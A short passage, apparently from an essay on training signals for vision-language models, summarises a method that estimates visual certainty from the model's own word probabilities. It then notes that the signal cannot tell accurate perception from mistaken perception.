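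Labels for perception are hard to get, so the method estimates visual certainty from the model's own word probabilities. Certainty is high when altering the picture changes these probabilities a lot, which shows that the output depends on the picture, and when they are concentrated on particular words. Xiao and colleagues report better calibration and higher accuracy across thirteen benchmarks, and the benefits extended to tasks unlike those in training.

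Of the training signals discussed here, this one comes closest to rewarding a report of what the model perceives in the thin sense, because it measures whether the output depends on the picture. But it doesn't distinguish accurate perception from mistaken perception. If a low wall in the picture makes the model confident that there is a bench, altering the wall may change the answer a great deal, and the visual certainty will be high even though there is no bench.
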